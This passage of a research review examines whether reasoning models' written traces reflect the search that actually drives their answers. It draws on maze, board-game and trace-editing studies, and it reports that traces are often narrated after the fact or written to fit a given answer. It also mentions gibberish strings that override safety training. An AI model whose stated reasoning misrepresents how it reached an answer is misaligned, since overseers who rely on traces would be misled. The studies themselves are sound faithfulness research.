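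The association weakens on harder problems. In another experiment, networks trained on mazes whose A\* records ran from 1,000 to 3,500 tokens. Among correct paths for new mazes in that range, 88% followed a valid record. This fell to 62% for mazes that needed 3,500 to 4,000 tokens, and to 52% for those that needed 4,000 to 4,500. Accuracy also fell, from 68% to 35% and then 16%. A program that runs A\* follows the algorithm just as reliably on harder mazes, so the networks had learned something less general than A\*.

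In 7% to 8% of responses, a network trained on correct records wrote a legal search and then gave a different path from the one it had just found. This is the most direct evidence against the answer depending on the written search. Invalid records are weaker evidence because the validator passes or fails each one as a whole, so it would reject even a long, genuine search that reached the goal despite one mistake.

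#### Reinforcement learning

Valmeekam and colleagues then trained the networks further with the group-comparison method that DeepSeek used for R1. For the Wilson network, accuracy on its own kind of maze rose from 80% to 90%, and the share of correct paths that followed a valid record stayed at 97% to 98%. For the network trained on Searchformer-style mazes, accuracy rose from 56% to 89%, but that share fell from 81% to 43%. The swapped networks reached 99.5% and 98.5% on their own kinds of maze and still wrote no valid records.

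One would expect this from a reward that ignores the steps, since it may either preserve a working search or degrade it. But an invalid record may still be useful. The error that increased most was closing a cell that wasn't on the open list, which rose from 18% to 40% of the second network's responses. That error can be as minor as leaving out a "create" line, and an abbreviated search is still a search if later choices depend on the steps that remain.

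#### Record length

The mazes also allow a stricter test of whether longer records reflect harder problems, since the length of the real A\* record measures how much search each maze needs. Across all five kinds of maze, the ordinary correlation between the lengths of the Wilson network's records and the real ones was 0.008, and the rank correlation was 0.41. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that length is largely unrelated to difficulty.

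On the familiar Wilson mazes alone, though, the rank correlation between record length and the amount of search required was 0.98. On Searchformer-style mazes, which were unfamiliar, it was 0.02. In a related test, the same network had to cross an empty grid, which takes A\* very little work. It succeeded in 5 of 100 cases and often wrote until it reached its limit of about 32,000 tokens. On unfamiliar problems, a long record was more likely a sign that the network was failing than that the problem required a lot of search.

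#### A pretrained model behaves differently

Reasoning models learn from large amounts of human text before they are trained on traces. To get closer to that case, Valmeekam and colleagues took Qwen3-8B, a pretrained model with 8 billion parameters, and trained it further on 50,000 Wilson mazes, with the search records written as English sentences. They call the results largely consistent with those for the small networks.

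The results on the main question were the reverse, with the model trained on correct records doing better than the one trained on swapped records on all five kinds of maze. The gap was tiny on Wilson and Kruskal mazes because both models solved nearly all of them. On depth-first mazes, the model trained on correct records found the path 99.3% of the time, compared with 76.6% for the one trained on swapped records. A model trained without records scored 78.2% on depth-first mazes and beat the swapped-record model on four of the five kinds, so the irrelevant text brought no benefit. On the three kinds of maze without loops, every correct path from the model trained on correct records came after a valid record.

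The finding that irrelevant records work as well as correct ones comes from networks trained only on mazes, and it didn't carry over to Qwen3, the one pretrained model in the study. The Qwen3 result comes from a single experiment, though, and Valmeekam and colleagues suspect that the model had already been trained on mazes. Qwen3 also did better on Drunkard mazes when trained with no records (61.5%) than with correct ones (53.4%).

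### Dots in place of words

Training on swapped records raised the small Wilson network's accuracy from 10% to 83%. This gain needs explaining even if the pretrained model showed none. Writing the records may have taught the network general facts about grids and neighbouring cells. The extra tokens also give it thousands more forward passes before it has to output a path.

*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), a New York University study by Jacob Pfau, William Merrill and Samuel Bowman, isolates the effect of extra passes by using strings of dots, which carry no information about the problem. Learning to write ordinary steps wasn't enough to teach the networks to use dots. When the researchers trained networks on a mixture of dot sequences and steps adapted to each problem, dots didn't improve results on the two longer sizes of problem. On a shorter size, one network exceeded 95% accuracy with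 dots, but it still reached 93% with only a tenth of them, so it was hardly using them.

Larger models can gain a little from such filler without special training. In *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), the open-weight models DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 answered short questions that require an intermediate result. The prompts included five worked examples that also contained filler. On a two-step question about the position of a letter, adding dots or numbers after the question raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 61% to 70%. On another task, 50 dots raised the model's accuracy only from 21% to 24%. Filler placed before the question didn't help. This is consistent with the benefit coming from extra computation on the question, because a Transformer can't use text it hasn't reached yet.

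Unlike a written search, filler dots don't record intermediate results. The extra passes they provide let the network do more work in parallel, but not build a longer chain of dependent steps. Dots could therefore plausibly replace a short search, but not a long one that has to keep track of earlier results.

### A search that didn't transfer

A very different failure occurs when a model learns to write each step of a search but doesn't act on the results. In *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought*, independent researcher Harsh Patel (2026) tried to turn solver programs for nine kinds of puzzle into reasoning traces. Each program described its steps in words, and Patel used the text to train a small add-on to Nemotron, an open-weight model with 30 billion parameters. After training, the model scored about 99% or more on four simple tasks, such as Roman numerals and unit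 conversion.

The model failed on cryptarithms. Each of these puzzles gives a few sums in which unfamiliar symbols stand for the digits and operations, and the solver must work out the code and apply it to a new sum. A backtracking program answers 71% of them. The model scored at most 7% with each of eleven trace designs, and neither reinforcement learning nor training on its own successful attempts helped.

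Patel checked 100 of the model's traces line by line. In one, the task required a product ending in 4. The model wrote "6\*4 ends 4", listed a few more products, and ended the same line with "none matches -> drop", contradicting the evidence it had just written. Among 390 lines of this kind, the arithmetic was always correct, but the verdict followed from the numbers only 35% of the time. This is a clear example of narrated evaluation, and finding it required no access to the model's activations.

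Patel attributes the problem to training, where "none matches" always follows a line in which nothing matched, so the model can learn the phrase without learning when to use it. The mistake becomes visible only when the model writes its own lines. The training text also left out most of the search, because a puzzle can have about 50 billion combinations of digits and operations, by Patel's count, and the model could write at most 7,680 tokens. The examples therefore had to reach conclusions that their visible steps didn't justify.

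To test this explanation, Patel revealed the code for the digits, so the model no longer had to search for it, and trained the model again. Accuracy rose from 3% to 57%. Revealing half the code raised it to only 5%. These figures come from only 42 puzzles and one training run per condition, but the difference is too large to be due to chance.

In another of the nine tasks, the model must find a hidden rule that transforms strings of eight binary digits. The model scored about 5% after training on traces that Patel wrote by hand. When it trained instead on its own successful attempts, its score rose from 53% to 68% over two rounds. Patel's explanation is that someone who already knows the rule tends to jump to it when writing the trace, whereas the model's own successes contain searches that it can carry out.

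The paper's title goes further than this evidence supports. A model can't learn a search from examples that leave out the searching, but it can learn one that fits in its trace. Searchformer's networks learned to write A\* searches, which are perfectly verifiable and fitted into the text in full. Even the model that won the competition that supplied the puzzles kept some search in its trace. It memorized 4,205 patterns, each with a short list of possible solutions. It recalled the list for each sum, then used depth-first search to check the possibilities against the other sums.

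### The case against calling it thinking

Kambhampati's group, which also ran the maze experiments, concludes from this kind of evidence that traces in general shouldn't be treated as a view into how a model reached its answer. The group accepts that traces raise accuracy and can have an interpretable meaning, but argues that this meaning may be an accident of the human text in the training data and that users shouldn't rely on it. The objection doesn't extend to the commands that a model sends to other software, which the receiving program must be able to interpret.

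Kambhampati and colleagues disagree with other researchers about DeepSeek's "aha moment". A person who says "aha" may have suddenly changed their mind. They argue that a language model has no such internal state, and that the forward pass after "aha" differs from the one before only in having one more token in its input. This is a good reason not to treat the word as a report of an insight. The word could still have an effect, since a search in text works by adding tokens that change what the model writes next.

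In place of thinking, Kambhampati and colleagues propose that traces are learned additions to the prompt. For a task *T*, some additional text *PA* may make the model more likely to solve it:

P(the model solves *T* given *T* + *PA*) > P(the model solves *T* given *T* alone).

On this view, training teaches the model to produce a *PA* that helps with each task, even if it makes sense to no one. They cite as a precedent the strings of apparent gibberish that can make a model ignore its safety training. They suggest that a trace may help by making an unfamiliar problem look more like the model's training data. Speaking to Quanta Magazine, Kambhampati called a similar idea "approximate retrieval" and compared it to mumbling words to jog one's memory.

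This description is hard to fault, but it is compatible with genuine search. The line "8 × 3 leaves two numbers over" is also an addition to the prompt, and it may raise the chance of success because the model reads it and tries something else. The inequality holds both in that case and when a string of dots helps. We can find out which kind of help a trace gives only by changing its content, as the experiment with swapped records did.

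Kambhampati and colleagues cite other work in which wrong or damaged text did little harm. Models fine-tuned on question-answering examples with incorrect steps did better than those trained on correct steps. In a study of mathematics and programming, small models improved greatly after training on traces full of wrong calculations. The group also worries about how traces affect the people who read them. In one of its studies, showing users the trace or a summary of it made them more likely to accept the answer, whether or not it was right. The group recommends checking the solutions themselves.

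Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI was much more dismissive of the critical papers when he spoke to Quanta Magazine. *The Illusion of Thinking*, a 2025 paper from Apple, reported that reasoning models' accuracy collapsed on some puzzles. Bubeck called the results "wrong", blamed a training quirk in models that are now obsolete, and said that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the problem. He may be right about Apple's puzzles, and he suggested running the tests again. But his objection doesn't apply to the maze experiments, which weren't meant to measure the abilities of leading models. They showed that a Transformer can give correct answers after an irrelevant search, and newer models don't change that. They didn't establish how often this happens in the models people use.

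Korbak and colleagues' argument about working memory is a stronger reply. Kambhampati and colleagues write that no theory connects a trace's meaning to the answer, beyond the fact that earlier tokens affect the probabilities of later ones. The working-memory argument is part of such a theory for long problems, though it doesn't settle whether the words carry their ordinary meaning. A model that learned from human writing will probably start out using words in roughly their usual sense, but rewards for correct answers do little to preserve that usage. Pavel Izmailov, who worked on Anthropic's first reasoning models, told Quanta Magazine that he doubts such training encourages faithful traces at all. Kambhampati and colleagues likewise expect whatever meaning traces now have to fade as developers do more of this training.

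## A board-game test of whether written lookahead drives the move

The maze experiments used small networks trained on search records, some of which were deliberately useless. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied models that companies had already released. They had the models play a board game, converted each reasoning trace into a tree of moves, and asked which parts of the tree could explain the move the model made. They then deleted parts of some traces to see whether the move changed. A two-player game suits this question because a good player has to consider the opponent's replies, so researchers can count how many moves ahead each trace goes.

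### The game and the tournament

In four-in-a-row, two players take turns placing pieces on a board with 4 rows and 9 columns. A piece can go on any empty square, unlike in Connect Four, where pieces drop to the bottom. The first player to get four pieces in a line in any direction wins. Chen and colleagues preferred it to chess because chess games are so common in training text that a model might produce a good move from memory instead of planning one. Psychologists had also studied how people play four-in-a-row.

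The tournament had 27 entrants. A network run at two effort settings counted as two. Each pair of entrants played four games, for a total of 1,404. On each turn, a model received the rules and the current position, written as a line of letters and numbers, and replied with the row and column of its move. Thirteen entrants, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, didn't return their full reasoning. The analysis therefore covers 9,696 traces from the other 14, which include DeepSeek-R1, Kimi-K2-Thinking and gpt-oss-120b.

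### From a trace to a tree of moves

GPT-5 read every trace and listed the moves the model had explicitly considered. These moves form a tree, with the model's own candidates at depth 1, the opponent's replies at depth 2, the model's answers to those at depth 3, and so on. Each level is one *ply*, a single move by one player. Suppose a model considers playing at (2,4), notes that the opponent could answer at (1,3) or (2,2), and then considers (0,3) without going further. Its tree has two candidates, the first with two replies. A deeper node in these trees is a move further into the future, whereas in the trees other researchers have drawn from traces it is usually a later step in the reasoning.

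To check GPT-5's work, a person transcribed 140 traces by hand, ten from each entrant. The whole tree matched in 75.0% of them, with a single misplaced move counted as a failure. Trees that didn't match typically differed by one node. The maximum depth matched in 98.6% of traces and the number of candidates in 87.9%. GPT-5 found 97% of the candidates but only 84% of the moves at depth 4. It also wrongly listed more moves at that depth, which roughly offset the ones it missed, so the trees weren't systematically shallower than the traces.

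Chen and colleagues also tried a simple program that picks out anything written as a coordinate. It found 18.1 coordinates per trace, whereas the person had marked 6.3 moves. Models also mention squares when they describe the position, and the program can't distinguish a description such as "White has a piece at (1,3)" from a plan to play there.

### Breadth, depth and winning

Entrants that wrote larger trees won more often. Within a single model, gpt-oss-120b also wrote larger trees and won more games at high reasoning effort than at medium effort. This is causal evidence that the effort setting improves play. Chen and colleagues call it causal evidence that search improves play, but a higher setting also gives the model more forward passes, whatever it writes during them.

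The trees were shallow. Chen and colleagues took the depth of the deepest move in each tree and averaged it over each entrant's turns. These averages ranged from 1.00 to 3.48 plies, with a mean of 1.78, so on many turns the model wrote down no reply by the opponent. In the 140 traces that the person transcribed, about 70% of the moves were candidates at depth 1, and 14% were at depth 3 or beyond.

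Breadth, the number of candidates considered, predicted win rate better than depth did. In a linear regression of win rate on both, the coefficient was 0.075 for breadth (*p* = 0.0025) and −0.015 for depth (*p* = 0.82). Among entrants that considered the same number of candidates, those that looked further ahead showed no sign of winning more. But the regression has only 14 data points, several from the same family of models. Entrants that searched more broadly also tended to search more deeply, which makes the two effects hard to separate.

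### How far ahead people look

Chen and colleagues contrast these depths with the 4 to 6 moves that van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) inferred for people in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*. Van Opheusden and colleagues wrote a program that plays somewhat like a person and adjusted it to predict each individual's moves as well as possible, so the human figure does not come from a transcript. The program scores positions with a quick formula and repeatedly extends the line of play that currently looks best for both sides. It ignores moves that look poor and sometimes overlooks a pattern on the board. A person's *planning depth* is the length of the best line in the program's tree. The program correctly predicted 40.8% of moves in games between people and gave some indication of how long they took and which squares they looked at.

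Van Opheusden and colleagues warn against taking the figure too literally. It is higher than participants' own accounts of their thinking suggest and higher than some earlier studies found. The program often keeps searching after its choice has stopped changing, and when the researchers gave it a rule for stopping earlier, the estimated depth fell. They also say that the later moves in its plan are only loosely worked out. The comparison is therefore between the length of an inferred line of play and the number of moves a language model wrote down. A language model may look further ahead in its activations than in its text, and a person thinking aloud might name only a move or two.

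Experience also matters. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* represents expert players with a search of about depth 5, because that estimate came from people who had played this game for hours. It compares this with a simpler, shallower search model for people reasoning about an unfamiliar game. A language model that has seen little four-in-a-row may be more like those newcomers.

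Chen and colleagues also write that deeper search drives human expertise, a stronger claim than the human data support. In one experiment by van Opheusden and colleagues, over five sessions, 30 people gained about 90 points on the Elo scale, which is used to rate chess players. The researchers attributed 36 of those points to deeper planning and 46 to fewer oversights. In another experiment, players with more time per move planned more deeply but played no better.

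### Four rules for choosing a move

Shallow trees don't show whether the models used the lookahead that they did write. To investigate this, Chen and colleagues compared four rules for turning a tree into a move. All four start from a formula, adapted from van Opheusden and colleagues, that gives any position *s* a score:

*h*(*s*) = *w*₀[φ₀(*s*, own) − φ₀(*s*, opponent)] + Σᵢ *w*ᵢ[*C* φᵢ(*s*, own) − φᵢ(*s*, opponent)].

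Here φ₀ measures how close a player's pieces are to the centre of the board. The other four terms count patterns: two adjacent pieces, two pieces with a gap, three pieces, and a completed four. Incomplete patterns count only if the opponent hasn't blocked them. The weights *w* determine how much each pattern matters, and a value of *C* above 1 means the player gives its own patterns more weight than the opponent's. Chen and colleagues fitted *w* and *C* to each entrant's moves.

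The rules differ in which moves they consider and in how they calculate the value *V*(*s*) of the position that a move leads to.

| Rule | Moves considered | Value *V*(*s*) |
|---|---|---|
| No-tree | All legal moves | *h*(*s*) |
| Myopic | Candidates in the trace | *h*(*s*), whatever lies deeper in the tree |
| Full-tree | Candidates in the trace | *h*(*s*) if the tree stops at *s*; otherwise the highest *V* among the next positions if it is the model's turn, or the lowest if it is the opponent's |
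| Discount | Candidates in the trace | *h*(*s*) if the tree stops at *s*; otherwise (1 − γ) *h*(*s*) + γ × (that highest or lowest *V*) |

The full-tree rule is *minimax*, a standard method in game-playing programs. It assumes that the opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the player, and it carries values back from the end of each line to the first move. In the discount rule, γ can range from 0, which gives the myopic rule, to 1, which gives minimax. All four rules then turn values into probabilities, so that a candidate *i* has probability

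P(*i*) = exp(*V*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*V*ⱼ).

Suppose a model considers two moves. Move A leads to a position that scores 3, but the model mentions two replies, after which the position scores −2 or 1. Move B leads to a position that scores 2, and the replies to it lead to scores of 1.5 or 1.8. The myopic rule compares 3 with 2 and prefers A, with a probability of 73%. Minimax assumes the worst reply in each case, so it compares −2 with 1.5 and prefers B, with a probability of 97%. Under the discount rule,

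*V*(A) = 3(1 − γ) − 2γ = 3 − 5γ

*V*(B) = 2(1 − γ) + 1.5γ = 2 − 0.5γ

and the preference switches from A to B once γ exceeds 1/4.5, or about 0.22. If a model keeps playing moves like A after writing down the damaging reply, it probably isn't using what it wrote about that reply.

### The myopic rule predicts best

Chen and colleagues judged each rule by the probability it gave to the moves the models played. They left out Llama-3.3-70B, which had fewer than 20 usable trees. The myopic rule did better than the full-tree rule for each of the other 13 entrants. On turns where only one rule predicted the move played, the myopic rule was correct 1,236 times and the full-tree rule 512 times. The full-tree rule fell further behind for entrants that searched more deeply, and the fitted γ was near zero for every entrant.

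To check that their method could tell the two rules apart, Chen and colleagues generated artificial choices from each rule and fitted both rules to them. For 12 of the 13 entrants, the rule that had generated the choices fitted them better, whichever rule it was. They also replaced the formula's patterns, which came from research on people, with plain counts of the pieces in every possible line of four. The myopic rule still fitted better than the full-tree rule for every entrant, but γ was no longer near zero for three of them. It was 0.21 for gpt-oss-120b at high effort, 0.23 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking, and 0.44 for gpt-oss-120b at medium effort. Chen and colleagues describe these values as small, but 0.44 is about twice the γ needed to switch the choice from A to B in the example.

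#### What the comparison can't show

The rules that use the tree also did better than the no-tree rule. Chen and colleagues take this as confirmation that the trees contain information about the decision, but the result was close to guaranteed. GPT-5 had instructions to list the final choice as a candidate, and Chen and colleagues excluded any turn on which the chosen move wasn't in the tree. If a board has 30 empty squares and the trace has five candidates, a random guess among the candidates is therefore right six times as often as a random guess among the squares. The tree would help just as much if a model had chosen its move first and then described considering five options.

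The poor performance of the full-tree rule is more informative, but it has another possible explanation. An opponent's reply usually lowers the player's score, since it adds an enemy piece to the board. The full-tree rule therefore tends to lower the score of any candidate move for which the model mentions a reply, but not of one the model merely names. If the example included a move C that led to a position scoring 1.7, and the model wrote nothing about the replies to it, minimax would rank C above both A (−2) and B (1.5) only because those replies were missing. If models write the most lookahead about the moves they favour, the full-tree rule will predict badly even when the lookahead affects their decisions. Changing the patterns doesn't remove this problem, because one formula still has to score both kinds of position.

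The rules also leave out what the models wrote about each move. A tree records that a model considered (2,4), but not whether it then wrote "this wins" or "this loses", so the score comes from the formula instead. The comparison can therefore show whether a particular calculation over the tree fits the choices, but not whether the choices followed the evaluations in the trace, as the working definition of genuine search requires.

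### Deleting branches from the trace

Editing the traces comes closer to testing that. Chen and colleagues first did this with Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking, an open-weight reasoning model, and later extended the analysis to three models. Claude Opus 4.7 labelled each paragraph of a trace as a description of the board, part of the discussion of one candidate move (a *branch*), a general remark, or the final decision. It also listed the moves simulated in each paragraph, with their depths. On a sample of 150 paragraphs, it found 98% of the simulated moves that a person had marked, and gave nearly all of them the same depth as the person had.

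The researchers then removed some of the paragraphs, marked the reasoning as finished, and had the model give its move straight away. They removed the final decision in every condition so that the model could not copy it. When they removed the branch for the chosen move, they also removed any paragraph that compared that move with others. The table shows how often Qwen3-Next changed its move.

| Edit to the trace | Moves that changed |
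|---|---|
| Remove the final decision only | 2.1% |
| Also remove the largest rejected branch | 1.2% |
| Also remove the chosen branch instead | 32.0% |
| The same, but put back the chosen branch's depth-1 paragraphs | 4.1% |
| The same, but put back its deeper paragraphs as well | 3.7% |

Removing everything about the chosen move from the trace changed the model's decision about a third of the time, so in those cases the choice depended on the text. In the other two thirds, the model made the same move without the argument for it. Some of these moves were probably obvious from the position, such as blocking an opponent who has three in a row, and the board description left in the trace may have pointed to the threat. The model may also have worked out others in its activations, with or without the trace.

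The result for rejected branches doesn't help to tell search from narration. A minimax program would also keep its choice, because deleting a lower-valued candidate doesn't change which one has the highest value. Game programs even save time by dropping a move as soon as one reply shows that it is worse than a move they have already examined. So the 1.2% isn't evidence that the model's rejected candidates were only narration. Chen and colleagues use the result as a control, and it does show that deleting a large block of text doesn't by itself disturb the choice. Since 1.2% is lower than the 2.1% for removing the final decision alone, differences of about a percentage point probably mean little.

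A better test, which Chen and colleagues didn't try, would leave the rejected move in the trace and change its evaluation. If the model rejected move A because the opponent had a strong reply, an experimenter could rewrite the passage so that the reply fails. A model that was searching should then tend to switch to A.

### Did the shallow paragraphs contain deep conclusions?

Putting back the depth-1 paragraphs almost restored the original choices, and putting back the deeper ones made hardly any further difference. Chen and colleagues consider this the most important result and conclude that deep lookahead has a negligible causal effect on the move.

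That conclusion requires the depth-1 paragraphs to be free of anything the model learned by looking ahead, and they may well not be. A paragraph belonged to this group if the only moves it simulated were the model's own possible next moves. Consider this invented passage:

> If I play (1,4), Black has to block at (1,5), and then (2,4) gives me two threats at once.
>
> So (1,4) is winning.

The first paragraph simulates three moves in a row, so it counts as deep. The second mentions only (1,4), so it counts as shallow, even though its conclusion that (1,4) wins came from the lookahead in the first. If an experimenter puts back only the second paragraph, the model can read that conclusion and will probably play (1,4). The deep paragraph would then look unnecessary, even though the model might never have written the conclusion without it.

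The timing of the edits adds to the problem, because the researchers changed the trace only after the model had finished it. The model then had at most 64 tokens to answer and could not reason further. If lookahead works by changing which verdict the model writes, it had already had its effect, since the verdict was already in the trace. To measure that effect, an experimenter would have to cut the trace off before the verdict, alter the deep line of play, and let the model continue writing.

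The depth-1 paragraphs also restore the move's name. If a trace never mentions the model's preferred move, the model may choose something else simply because the text discusses other moves. Any sentence containing "(1,4)" might then restore the choice, even one that didn't evaluate the move. An experimenter could test this by restoring the name without the evaluation.

### Shallow search and narrated depth

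Despite these problems, the most likely interpretation is that the models carried out a shallow search that affected their moves, and that most of their deeper lookahead was narration. Verdicts left in the shallow paragraphs could explain the deletion result, but not why the myopic rule predicted the moves best. The way minimax treats unexplored candidates could explain the myopic rule's success, but not why entrants that looked further ahead won no more often than others with the same number of candidates. Little use of deep lookahead would explain all three findings. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* also reports a "myopic horizon" on a range of tasks, based on models' hidden states instead of their text.

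The shallow part counts as genuine search under the working definition if the model compares several candidates and acts on its evaluations. Hutchinson and colleagues would be less willing to call it search, because they don't count a single step of choosing between options.

These results come from one game on a small board and from models released by the end of 2025. They cover the reasoning of only one closed model, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, because the closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI didn't return full traces. Stronger models may look further ahead or make better use of what they find.

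Chen and colleagues suggest several reasons why a model might write lookahead and not use it. A Transformer may be bad at carrying values back through a tree whose parts are scattered over a long text. It may also have learned to react to obvious threats instead of working through replies. Or ignoring the deep lines may produce better moves, because the model tracks the board less reliably with each imagined move. Chen and colleagues propose training that explicitly rewards the use of deep lookahead. If the last explanation is correct, such training would do harm unless the model also got better at tracking the board.

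## Whether the answer was settled before the search was written

If a model has fixed its answer before it weighs the candidates, the weighing is narration, however careful it looks. Most attempts to detect this rely on some version of that criterion, but "fixed" can mean several things. It can mean that a researcher can predict the answer from the network's activations early in the trace, or that the model would already give that answer if someone interrupted it and asked for one. In either case, the weighing is narration only if the model would also give the same answer whatever it wrote in the meantime. A chess player who likes a move at first sight, checks it for a minute and then plays it has made a predictable choice, but would have played something else if the check had shown the move to be a blunder.

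### Removing or replacing the whole trace

Two studies from 2023, before the first reasoning models, set the pattern for later tests. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Miles Turpin and colleagues biased questions towards a particular answer and found that models often wrote plausible explanations for that answer. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut traces short, paraphrased them or replaced them with filler, and found that this changed the answer only in some cases.

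Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, turned such edits into three scores. Each compares the probability *p* that the model gives its own answer after its own trace with the probability *p*′ that it gives the same answer after an edit. For two of the scores the formula is

score = (log *p* − log *p*′) / −(log *p* + log *p*′).

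*Necessity* measures the effect of removing the trace, and *substantivity* measures the effect of replacing it with an equally long trace about an unrelated task. *Paraphrasability* measures the effect of rewording the trace. Its sign is opposite to that of the other two, so the score is negative when rewording does damage. A score near 0 on any of the three means that the edit made no difference.

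To test the scores, Liu and colleagues trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter model to have known faults. One version received the answer along with each question and learned to write an ordinary trace anyway. Another learned to write about the wrong task before answering, and a third learned to write in a code that replaced numbers and key terms. The table gives the scores they expected.

| Type of trace | Necessity | Paraphrasability | Substantivity |
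|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | Positive | Near 0 | Positive |
| Written to fit a given answer | Near 0 | No prediction | No prediction |
| About an unrelated task | Positive | Near 0 | Near 0 |
| In code | Positive | Negative | Positive |

Each fault showed up in the score designed for it, although the signal from coded traces faded with further training on one of the three tasks. The test of necessity was easy, however. When Liu and colleagues removed the trace from the model that was given the answers, they left the answer in the prompt, so the model only had to copy it. A model that had worked out the answer internally before writing the trace would be harder to detect.

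The scale can also mislead. If removing the trace lowers the probability of the answer from 99% to 90%, necessity is 0.83. If it lowers the probability from 50% to 10%, necessity is only 0.54. A model that gives its answer 90% of the time without a trace can therefore score higher on necessity than one that gives it only 10% of the time. High scores on both necessity and substantivity also don't show that a trace contains a search, since a long multiplication would score well on both.

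### Answers that come up again and again

A less intrusive approach is to note when the final answer first appears and what happens afterwards. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) used a language model to find every candidate answer in traces by eight reasoning models on five mathematics benchmarks, with 3,427 traces per model. People judged 94% of 426 sampled extractions to be correct. Kang and colleagues call the text between one candidate answer and the next a *reflection*.

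Over 90% of reflections left the previous answer unchanged, whether it was right or wrong. In most cases, fewer than 2% of reflections changed a wrong answer to a right one. The text after the first candidate answer made up between 16.8% and 47.8% of tokens, depending on the model, but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, which looks more like a habit than a response to doubt.

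These percentages slightly understate how useful the checking is, because checking can only fix answers that are wrong. If a model's first answers are right 70% of the time and its final answers 73%, it has fixed a net tenth of its mistakes. That is still a small improvement for a third of the text.

Kang and colleagues also trained two ordinary language models on sets of traces cut off after the first candidate answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth. Each set had the same total number of tokens. Training on the longest traces gave about 4 points higher accuracy than training on the shortest. Nearly all the gain (3.75 points) came from better first answers, and only 0.3 points came from later corrections. Training on text full of self-checks apparently made the models better at solving problems but barely better at correcting themselves.

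Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, found the same repetition in three models with 32 billion parameters. They counted *answer proposals*, sentences in which the model arrives at an answer and could plausibly stop. Across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and general knowledge, traces contained about eight proposals on average, but around 87% of traces proposed only one distinct answer. (The average of eight covers all traces. Those with a single distinct answer averaged between five and nine proposals, depending on the model.)

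A model that proposes the same answer eight times is at best verifying it, not searching among eight candidates, and if no check could have failed, it is narrating. But neither study shows that the answer was settled before the model began to weigh alternatives, because most of the weighing may come before the first proposal. In Kang and colleagues' data, every model spent more than half of its tokens before that point. Cheng and colleagues also excluded tentative guesses such as "Maybe the answer is X". Under their definition, the invented trace in which the model rejects 8 × 3 and then finds 8 / (3 − 8/3) would probably contain one distinct answer, even if rejecting 8 × 3 led the model to the solution.

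Such results depend on how researchers find the first answer. *The First Impression Problem* (2025) splits a trace at blank lines or at words such as "Wait" and "But", then takes the earliest piece that contains the final answer. This shows when the final answer first appeared, but not whether the model had proposed a different one before it.

### Changing one step at a time

Whole-trace tests can't distinguish a trace where every step matters a little from one where a single step matters a lot. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, measured the effect of each step separately. They slightly changed the numbers in a step, had the model answer immediately after the words "The final result is", and compared its confidence in the original answer with and without the change.

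They did this in two settings. In one, all the earlier steps were intact, so a large effect means the model needed this step. In the other, they also altered the numbers in the earlier steps, so a large effect means this step could lead the model to the answer largely on its own. The *True-Thinking Score* is the average size of the two effects. For example, if altering a step lowers the model's confidence from 95% to 94% when the earlier steps are intact, and from 40% to 10% when they aren't, the score is (0.01 + 0.30) / 2 = 0.155.

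Zhao and colleagues call a step *decorative* if its score is at most 0.005, so the two effects add up to no more than one percentage point. On MATH, a set of competition-style problems, the share of decorative steps ranged from nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B to nearly 60% for Qwen3.6-35B, with Kimi-K2.6 at about 35%. Most decorative steps were intermediate calculations, but some were self-checks. Steps with large effects were rare. In traces by a small distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 on harder problems, only 6.4% of steps scored above 0.3.

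The second setting handles redundancy. If a trace derives the same number twice, altering one copy may change nothing because the model can use the other, and a test that altered only one step at a time would classify both as decorative. Altering all the earlier steps removes the spare copy, but it also removes any results that the step relies on. For example, "8 divided by 1/3 is 24" is of little use when the earlier lines no longer show where the 1/3 came from. A step that works only in combination with others may therefore still score too low.

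A more serious problem for the study of search is that the model has to answer immediately, so the score will tend to undervalue any step whose effect comes through the text that follows. "Try a fraction" may be the turning point of the search, but it has no number to alter and doesn't help a model that must answer before it can try one. The score suits calculations that lead directly to the answer.

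Zhao and colleagues found that deleting the lowest-scoring half of the steps preserved most of the accuracy, whereas deleting high-scoring steps quickly reduced it. This is evidence that the scores identify what the model needs once the trace is finished, though a step that states the answer will naturally score high and lower accuracy when deleted. Training a model on its own pruned traces shortened its traces on MATH from 732 tokens to 488, a cut of a third, not the 66% they report.

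Zhao and colleagues also showed that a model can write a correct check without using it. After they altered the numbers in earlier steps, some models gave the wrong answer even though the trace contained a correct self-check that should have led them back to the right one. The researchers then took the average difference in activations between high-scoring and low-scoring steps and added it to the activations for the unused check. At best, this made the model recover the right answer in about 51% of these cases. The wording of the check stayed the same, so the intervention must have changed whether the model used it.

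### Letting the model write the rest again

To capture the effects that come through later text, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, let the model continue writing. For each sentence in a trace, they cut the trace just before it and had the model write the rest 100 times. They kept the continuations that began with a sentence of different meaning, and compared the answers with those from 100 continuations that kept the original sentence. The sentence's importance is

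*D*[ *p*(answer without the sentence) ‖ *p*(answer with the sentence) ],

where *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It is zero if the sentence makes no difference to the answers.

One problem was to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model, a distilled DeepSeek-R1 with 14 billion parameters, first pursued the answer 20. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and takes only three digits. Between sentences 6 and 12, the share of continuations that reached the correct answer steadily fell. In sentence 13, the model proposed converting the number to decimal first, and the share rose sharply. The model then calculated 419,430, worked out that this takes 19 binary digits, pointed out the conflict with 20, and eventually explained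 it.

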